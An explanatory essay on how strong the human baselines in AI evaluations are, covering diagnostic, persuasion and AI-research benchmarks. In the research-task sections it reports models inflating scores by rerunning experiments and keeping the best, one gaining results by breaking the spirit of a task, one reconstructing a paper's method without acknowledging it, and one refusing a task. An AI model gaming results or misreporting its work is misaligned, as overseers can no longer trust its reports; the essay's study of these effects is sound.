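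The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised another objection to the 2025 study, asking whether the AI was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", medical slang for rare and common diseases. Nori and colleagues admitted that they did not know how well the system would diagnose everyday conditions. They also had no healthy patients in the study, so they could not measure how often it would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

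The emergency cases in the 2026 study partly answer this. The AI did about as well on them as on the hard cases, while the doctors did better than they had on the hard cases, so the AI's lead fell to 33 points. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study with a smaller lead of 12 points, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of emergency cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. The two leads are not strictly comparable, because the scoring differed and the model in the second study received the patients' histories instead of having to ask for them.

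The patients in Microsoft's hard cases are also simulated, and the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a test result. Nori and colleagues published the record of one encounter, with a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath. The AI eventually raised the possibility of Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues, and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays. The Gatekeeper generated results for both that pointed strongly to that disease, though real test results are often less clear.

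Nori and colleagues reply that inventing results keeps the test realistic for anyone who takes a different route from the original doctors. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis. The human doctors also used the same Gatekeeper. But if its results are unusually clean, they favor whoever thinks of the right rare disease, and a model trained on the medical literature probably has its greatest advantage there.

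### The limit set by the answer key

The test treats the published diagnosis as correct. The doctors who investigated the real patient made that diagnosis, so they would score 100 per cent, and the AI could at best equal them. If the published diagnosis were wrong in five cases out of a hundred, an AI that was right every time would score 95 per cent, while the doctors would still score 100. The Judge gives full marks for a more specific version of the published diagnosis, but it cannot reward a different diagnosis that is better.

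Nobody measured that score of 100, so it is not evidence that hospital teams are better than the AI. The test includes only cases that somebody has solved, and the teams had the real patient and as much time as they needed. They would not get every new case right. A biopsy or laboratory test probably settled the diagnosis in many cases, so the answer key may contain few errors. However, the test cannot detect those errors, so it cannot show an AI surpassing the doctors who wrote the key, only those who took the test.

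In TheoPhysEval, the AI could be right where the answer key was wrong, and it sometimes was. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they went back to the specialists, they found that every disagreement came from a subtle error in the human solution. With the key corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each.

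This was possible because the right answer to a calculation does not depend on who worked it out. Anyone can check a derivation line by line, and a specialist rechecking it can find the mistake. But nobody can order another biopsy to check the diagnosis in a case the journal published in 2019.

The episode also provides a human baseline that the study was not designed to measure. The specialists had in effect answered the questions they contributed, working in their own fields with tools of their choice, which for some included AI. Their original answers contained several errors in total, while Astra missed one problem, so Astra outscored a panel made up of the expert on each problem. The specialists were not sitting an exam, though, and might have checked their work more carefully if they had been. Chandra and colleagues say some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers"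 at concrete calculations, but they do not extend this claim to the rest of physics, such as choosing which problems are worth solving.

Re-marking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise an AI's score but never lower it. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, perhaps by relying on the same faulty formula in the literature, nobody would have noticed. This probably didn't happen often, because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess.

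Astra failed only one problem, which showed a curve and required an equation that would produce it. The problem's author had started with the equation and so already knew the answer, an advantage much like that of the doctors who wrote up the journal's cases. No other agent solved the problem either.

In medicine, patients' later outcomes could serve the same purpose as rechecking in physics. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. If that study follows patients long enough to see whether their treatment works, it could reveal cases in which the AI was right and the doctors were wrong.

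## Persuasion against laypeople, professionals and champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters, whereas Microsoft tested its diagnostic system against only one kind of doctor. The AI systems and the people all had to change a stranger's mind in a text conversation. The AI systems beat every group, but when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the two were equally persuasive.

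### The task and its control group

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages (typically for about 14 minutes) with a partner who argued for the proposal, and then rated it again. Nobody told the 6,923 participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

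People's ratings can change between the two measurements even when nobody tries to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had a control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, and subtracted that group's average change from the average change after conversations with a persuader. If agreement rose by 10 points on average after conversations with debaters and by 2 points in the control group, the debaters' effect would be 8 points.

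The AI side consisted of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to rely on information, because earlier research had found this the most effective strategy. The AI's score is an average over these models, so a person who beat it would not necessarily have beaten the best model.

### How the researchers chose and prepared the people

The first group consisted of 132 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They were representative of the British public, had no preparation, and could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth.

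To find better persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament on the same task. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers competed. Roughly the best tenth were invited to the main experiment, and 87 took part. The researchers doubled their hourly pay, offered them prizes of up to £1,000, and paid them a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn a £7.50 bonus, and the average was about £8.

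The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted for the ten policies everyone would argue about, based on which they expected to defend most persuasively. They then had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations. They were offered the same prizes and a similar bonus.

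After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for a second experiment. They first spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

For the third experiment, the team recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

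| Group | People | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
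| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the AI's advantage over every group is much larger than chance would explain. Some of the differences between the human groups could be due to chance. For example, the canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, who were amateurs.

The last two rows may understate how much coaching helped. The 4.6-point lead is pooled from three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead comes from the second experiment alone. In the first experiment, the lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, so the like-for-like change is from 6.0 to 4.1. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Much of the narrowing probably came from other differences between the two experiments.

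Earlier comparisons were much less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders, although results varied widely between studies. Those studies used older models, and several tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

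In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.1, debated 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2 per cent of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants, above the average debater but below the best. Independent raters picked the winners, which is a different test from changing the mind of the person in the conversation.

### The search for exceptional individuals

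Group averages could hide a few people who are more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI's effect of 13.9 points in those experiments. The highest, 9.9 points, belonged to a coached debater.

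The average layperson held about 8 conversations and the average coached debater about 25, so a few unusually agreeable participants could make a mediocre persuader look excellent. To be cautious, the statistical method pulls each persuader's estimate towards their group's average.

Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these to chance, which they say would produce about 16 such results, but that figure assumes everybody was exactly as persuasive as the AI. Most people were clearly less persuasive, so chance should produce far fewer, and one or two of the three may have been as good as the AI. More conversations with those three people could have shown whether they were.

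The researchers also calculated that, if persuasive ability follows a bell curve within each group, a new person from any of the groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being more persuasive than the AI. This estimate is reasonable for an ordinary debater or Prolific worker, but it is weak evidence about a famously persuasive politician, who may not belong to any of these groups.

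Researchers cannot measure a composite of the best human result for each participant in persuasion, as the strictest baseline does in the chess and medical cases. A hundred doctors can diagnose the same case, but the first person to talk to a participant may change that participant's mind, so later persuaders might not have the same starting point.

### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants give up nothing by moving a slider on a survey. Each participant received a £1 bonus and talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

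The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

This is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, and the canvassers were raising money for a cause their firm knew well. But the donations were less than a pound, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary giving from such small amounts. People may readily give away money they have just received from a researcher. Canvassers usually seek a much larger donation or a regular one, which may take different skills.

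### The AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started to appear in less than a second. The second experiment therefore included a version of the AI whose replies were limited in speed and length.

Delaying the replies was easy, but language models follow instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues solved this by giving each model a new target every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *p* the share of the conversations already collected and *M* the model's average length so far, the new target was

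(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, suppose the target average was 51 words, and a model had averaged 57 halfway through the experiment. Its target for the rest would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, to bring the final average back to 51. The message lengths therefore matched only on average.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
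| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The true difference could still be a point or more in either direction, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the unrestricted AI's lead.

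The slowed AI is probably still more persuasive than most people. The limits made it 4.2 points less persuasive, while random laypeople were 8.2 points behind the unrestricted AI and canvassers were 5.9 behind. That would put the slowed AI about four points ahead of the laypeople and nearly two ahead of the canvassers, although this compares results from different experiments.

The limits mainly reduced how much the AI could tell people. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as figures or dates. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims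 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

### Skill per message, or speed as a skill

In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford attributes the result to the AI supplying more facts, rather than to any "sinister magic", because people find a case more convincing when it comes with more facts.

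The debaters seem to have made better use of each claim than the AI did. Coaching raised their number of checkable claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims in roughly the same number of words as the debaters, but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people with all the versions of the AI at an equal number of claims, the people were 1.4 points ahead, though this is just within the margin of error.

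Stafford also finds the result reassuring, because he expects the need for evidence to limit what anyone can be persuaded of. But in the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of the claims was false.

The other reading is that speed is part of the ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits "artificial constraints", and Linch describes them as handicaps. A campaign using an AI to win votes would have no reason to make it wait a minute and a half before each reply. A person who could instantly write 300 well-informed words on any of ten policies would seem an extraordinary debater, and their speed would count as part of their talent.

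The unrestricted result is the right one for estimating how an AI would perform in real text conversations, but the tie is more relevant to the ceiling claim. Any computer can produce words faster than a typist, so beating people on volume is weak evidence that the model's arguments are better than theirs.

However, the AI's speed depends on recall as well as typing. To send 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, a debater who could type as fast as the AI would still have to remember or look up the material, while the model draws on facts from a huge number of writers with different specialities. The limits removed both advantages at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot separate the effect of shorter messages from that of slower ones.

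Hackenburg and colleagues matched the two sides by slowing the AI and did nothing to speed up the human persuaders. The rules of the chat also slowed the persuaders, who could not start typing until the participant had replied. Nobody could copy and paste, which stopped persuaders from using another AI's text but also from using their own prepared answers. The researchers acknowledge that this ban may have held the human persuaders back.

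The debaters had researched the ten policies for hours. With a file of prepared paragraphs, they could have sent 300-word replies in seconds, which would have tested whether the AI keeps its lead when people are also fast. The lead might come largely from typing and recall, which good notes can replace. Or the AI might stay ahead because it adapts its facts to each participant's replies.

### What a text conversation leaves out

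Canvassers and debaters usually speak rather than type. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds a debater took to write 54 words, they could have said more than 200. An AI that talked aloud would have to keep to a pace the listener could follow. If the AI's lead comes mainly from how much information it gives, that lead could be much smaller in speech.

Speech and personal meetings also add a voice, a face, and the speaker's reputation, which text removes. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether these would favour human persuaders. They cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text, and that attentive listening over video did not make persuasion more effective.

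The persuaders and participants were also strangers, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who already trust each other, such as friends or a doctor and patient. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on the conversation, far longer than most people spend on a political message.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, the team asked participants in the first three experiments for their views again, and 2,782 answered. Among the conversations the team could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI only 1.5 points ahead. The fourth experiment's effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

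Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes these results as AI beating "the best humans we can find", but argues that nothing comparable has happened outside experiments. The quoted phrase overstates the baseline, because champion debaters excel at formal argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better. Linch distinguishes the typical person, the typical professional and the greatest human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. Using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and moving whole populations, Linch guesses that current AI is between the typical person and the typical professional. The experiments show it well above that level at the narrower task of arguing with a stranger by text.

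### What makes a human baseline strong

On the same task, the AI's lead over coached debaters was half its lead over random laypeople. Half of its apparent advantage over "humans" therefore depended on which humans the researchers recruited and how well they prepared them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, says that a fair human baseline takes effort similar to what developers put into trying many prompts and tools to get the best out of a model. People may need more time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, and without these the human score will be artificially low. The standard therefore asks developers to report how they motivated people, how much time people had and how much they used, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the AI's. For many of these points it cites work by Wei and colleagues on human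 baselines.

Some older tests of language models were run without that effort. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores behind SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems had overtaken people. On one reading task, the people behind the human score had earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, people had answered only 100 questions, about 3 per cent of the test, while the systems answered all of them. Some tasks combined human answers by majority vote, while another averaged individual scores. The paper also found errors in the answer keys. A system may beat such a baseline only because the people had little reason to be careful.

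Paying persuaders for results is a better incentive than paying them for their time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for persuading others to choose particular quiz answers, some of them wrong. The quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, followed the human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent. Since both sides had money at stake, it is hard to attribute the model's lead to bored opponents. But the human persuaders were ordinary Prolific workers, so the result shows only that the model beat motivated amateurs.

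Hackenburg and colleagues combined incentives, selection and preparation, and reported nearly everything *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for, but their results do not show which of the three mattered most. The tournament-selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, but they also had better pay, advance notice and three hours of practice. The debaters differed from both groups in training and experience as well. To measure the effect of money alone, the researchers would have needed to offer the larger prizes and bonuses to a second group of random laypeople.

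The canvassers' result suggests that experience with the exact task may matter a lot. They had years of professional experience and by far the highest hourly pay, but they had no practice conversations on the platform and no bonus for each success. The tournament winners had held about 13 conversations there before the main experiment. A few days of practice might have moved the canvassers well ahead of the amateurs, and it would have cost little compared with their £140 an hour.

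## AI research tasks with equal time and computing budgets

Hackenburg and colleagues had to slow an AI system down to compare it with human debaters on equal terms. A equal comparison is easier in machine learning research, because much of the work is running experiments on computer chips, which work at the same speed whoever designed the experiment. An expert and an AI system can work on the same problem with the same hardware for the same number of hours, but which of them does better can depend on how many hours they get.

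### Two hours or 32 hours

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended engineering problems in machine learning. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

An invented example shows how an agent can lead at first and an expert can overtake it given more time. Suppose that after two hours the agent has 40 points and the expert has 10, and that each fourfold increase in time adds 5 points to the agent's score and 40 to the expert's. The expert then leads by 50 to 45 after eight hours and by 90 to 50 after 32. The agent starts ahead because it reads the problem and writes code in minutes, but the expert gets more out of each additional hour.

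The 32 hours in RE-Bench were a total over several attempts, and only the best attempt counted. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the human score at 32 hours was the best of four attempts, not one person's score after 32 hours of work. Some of the humans' improvement between eight and 32 hours may therefore come from having more experts to choose from.

### How TasteVal matches experts and models

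The agents in RE-Bench are now two years old. *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, is a much newer comparison. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their eight tasks fix the problem in advance, so they measure only the design and interpretation of experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions cannot end up in training data, but they published one they did not use. It provides about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including Mandarin and Zulu. The researcher has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model to predict good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible. The researcher might test whether to filter out spam first, or how often to repeat the few Zulu pages.

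The experts and the models under test describe an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The coding agent does not know whether a person or a model wrote the description. Using a separate agent keeps a fast programmer from beating a better scientist. It could also have handicapped the models, so Jaffe and Sherburn ran a separate test in which Opus 4.8 both devised the experiments and carried them out. It did about as well as when it directed the coding agent.

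Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of use of a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The 40 hours count only while the chip is busy, and only one experiment can run at a time. In practice, chip time is the limit that matters. No expert ran out of elapsed time, and only 1.3 per cent of the models' attempts did.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All had research experience related to their task, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model's score is an average over six attempts per task.

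### How far ahead Opus 5.5 is

Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model's lead in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need for the same result. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, it uses the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach that score.

The compute multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the weaker side's final score, counting the weaker side's whole budget as its time. In the paper's example, the expert finishes 40 hours with a score of 1, which the model had reached after 20 hours, so the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. OpenAI's older model o1 was weaker than the experts and has a multiplier of 0.07, because they needed only about 7 per cent of its budget, or just under three hours, to match its final score.

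The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares the final results. If *y* is the model's final score, *n* the score of a deliberately naive solution and *e* the expert's score, it is

performance multiplier = (*y* − *n*) / (*e* − *n*).

On this scale, 0 means no better than the naive solution and 1 means as good as the expert. The model in the example ends at 1.5, which is its performance multiplier.

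| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is ahead of the experts on both measures, though the lower ends of its intervals are not far above 1. Fable 5.1 and Astra are probably ahead, but their intervals include 1. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out for everyone, including the experts, hardly changes Opus 5.5's compute multiplier.

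The figure of 2.30 comes partly from an indirect comparison, because comparing a model directly with the experts doesn't measure how far it exceeds their best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units using models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

The reversal seen in RE-Bench does not occur here. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped early, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would overtake the models if everyone had more chip time. Newer models seem to make better use of a long budget. 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts improved after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

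### Doubling in three months or in fifteen

Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Both multipliers describe the same attempts by the same models, but if both trends lasted another year, the compute multiplier would grow by a factor of 16 and the performance multiplier by a factor of 1.8.

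The compute and performance multipliers can differ so much because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, gaining 0.1 with each doubling of compute. A model that makes the same progress in half the time scores 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.1. A model four times as fast as the expert scores 1.2 after 40 hours. Opus 5.5's actual multipliers, 2.30 for compute and 1.14 for performance, fit this pattern well.

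A laboratory short of chips would care about the compute multiplier, because getting the same result in half the time is as useful to it as a chip twice as fast. The performance multiplier more directly measures whether AI systems produce better research than people, and by that measure Opus 5.5 is only 14 per cent above the experts. Both trends are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the compute multiplier and 8.4 to 29.8 months for the performance multiplier. The performance data also show weak signs of a recent acceleration, though chance alone would produce signs this strong about one time in eight.

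### What equal budgets leave unequal

Matching the chip and the clock left several other conditions unmatched.

| Condition | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 40 hours | The same |
| Clock time | 120 hours | The same |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Thinking | A median of 67 hours of work | As many tokens as the clock allows |
| AI help with designing and interpreting experiments | Forbidden | Does not apply |
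| Average cost of an attempt | $9,123 | $282 for Opus 5.5 |
| What counts | The best attempt on each task | The average over six attempts |

The 40 hours cover the experiments but not the computing that a model uses to reason about them. Opus 5.0 has a compute multiplier of 0.58 when it is set to reason briefly, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. It therefore scores below or above the expert baseline depending on how much it reasons, although the intervals overlap.

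Jaffe and Sherburn also required Opus 5.0 to produce 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish, unless the experiment finished sooner. On the tasks where they compared this with the model's normal highest setting, it was about 1.4 times as efficient with chip time and cost 53 per cent more. The efficiency gain could be due to chance. An expert can also think while an experiment runs, but not on that scale.

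The comparison favours the experts on money, because their attempts cost about 32 times as much as Opus 5.5's, including the chip and, for the experts, pay of $119 an hour. For the price of one human attempt, Opus 5.5 could make 32 and submit the one with the best score on the practice data, which would probably raise its result. But those 32 attempts would use 1,280 hours of chip time, compared with the expert's 40. A comparison can't match both money and chip time while the two sides' labour costs are so different.

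The experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague, between five and six per human attempt compared with one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. The rejections may have frustrated the experts, but they probably didn't lower scores much, because they used no chip time and became much rarer with practice.

The tasks also suit the models in that every experiment quickly produces a reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts did not attempt this harder version, which would surely have slowed them too, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with them. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

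### How good the best of three experts is

With 24 experts and eight tasks, an average of three people attempted each task. "The best expert" therefore means the best of about three. If skill follows a bell curve, the expected skill of the best of *n* randomly chosen people, measured in standard deviations above the average, is

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at skill *x*, Φ(*x*) is the share of people below that skill, and the integral runs over all skill levels.

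| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Share of all such experts above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |

Roughly one in five comparable experts would do better than the typical best of three. This baseline is well above the average expert but far below the best living expert.

Whether Opus 5.5 beats the human baseline could depend on the size of the group from which the best expert is chosen. Suppose each standard deviation of skill halves the chip time an expert needs. Going from the best of three to the best of ten then raises the baseline by a factor of 2^0.69, or about 1.6, and going to the best of a hundred raises it by a factor of about 3.2. Opus 5.5's multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.4 against the best of ten and to about 0.7 against the best of a hundred, so it would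 lose to the best of a hundred. The true spread between experts is unknown, but Jaffe and Sherburn saw a large variance in human performance.

The published interval of 1.15 to 4.37 does not account for uncertainty from the choice of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, but they kept the experts' results fixed. A different group of 24 experts could have set a higher or lower baseline.

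Luck helped the experts more than the models, because only the best human attempt on each task counted, while the models' scores are averages.

### A bar taken from a whole field's successes

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In this test, a model has to invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and had no internet access.

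Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for training time and excluding the gains that Sol got by breaking the spirit of the task reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Sol also achieved 92 per cent of the experts' improvement on TasteVal. Some of the difference between this and its 15 per cent on InnovationEval arises because TasteVal measures progress from a naive solution, whereas InnovationEval starts from a method that is already strong. Suppose a naive method scores 50, the best existing method 80 and the new human invention 90. A model that scores 82 has covered 80 per cent of the distance from the naive method to the invention, but only 20 per cent of the distance from the best existing method.

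The human baseline is also much stronger. A recruited expert is someone who was available and agreed to work on a set problem, and the result counts even if the expert has a bad week. SDPO became the baseline because it had worked, while most of the many ideas that researchers try for improving training methods fail. If the results of a thousand equally promising projects follow a bell curve, the best should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. SDPO need not be the best of a thousand, but it is among the more successful projects.

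The inventors of SDPO could also choose their problem, the part of research taste that TasteVal leaves out. Researchers in a field collectively try many problems at once, and most publications come from the ones that turned out to be solvable.

*TasteVal* contains some evidence that its experts would have struggled to meet such a standard. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort final submissions by originality. To count as "invented", a solution needed at least one structural component not found in the literature. None of the 540 model submissions qualified, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Of the human submissions, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known components, and 8 per cent substantially changed one. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for invention. Still, the experts Opus 5.5 beat were mostly recombining known ideas.

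InnovationEval shows that two models' results fell far short of a successful human invention, but not that the models did worse than a typical researcher, who might also fail to invent anything comparable in 3,000 hours of chip time. To find out, Epoch AI would have to recruit researchers who had not heard of SDPO and give them the same task and budget.

The high baseline is a weaker explanation for other results from the test. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but did not match its results. Astra came closest by partly reconstructing SDPO, though it did not acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye's team gave it the paper's text. Implementing a published method is ordinary work for a good research engineer, so these failures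 suggest that the models are weak at execution as well as invention.

Sol and Fable 5 also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Because of the best-of-*n* effect, noise alone should make the best of ten runs of a useless method look about 1.5 standard deviations better than the method's average. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The strongest experts in TasteVal guarded against this mistake. In their first experiment they measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

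### Matching tools when experts work with AI

The TasteVal experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This rule makes sense for the ceiling claim, because an expert who asks Opus 5.5 what to try next no longer provides a purely human baseline. But many researchers now use AI every day, so the experts may have performed below their best without it.

METR (2026) had trouble getting developers to work without AI in a study of 57 experienced software developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

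In the data METR collected, AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks missing from the data were likely to be those that AI helped most.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *cyborg evals*, argues that engineers who have become used to AI would be slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. It compares programmers who have never relied on AI, who are becoming scarce, to steel made before the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s. Those tests left slight radioactivity in the air that gets into new steel, so makers of sensitive instruments salvage metal from ships that sank earlier. If programmers who rely on AI have lost some skill, an AI system could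 overtake the unaided human baseline without improving.

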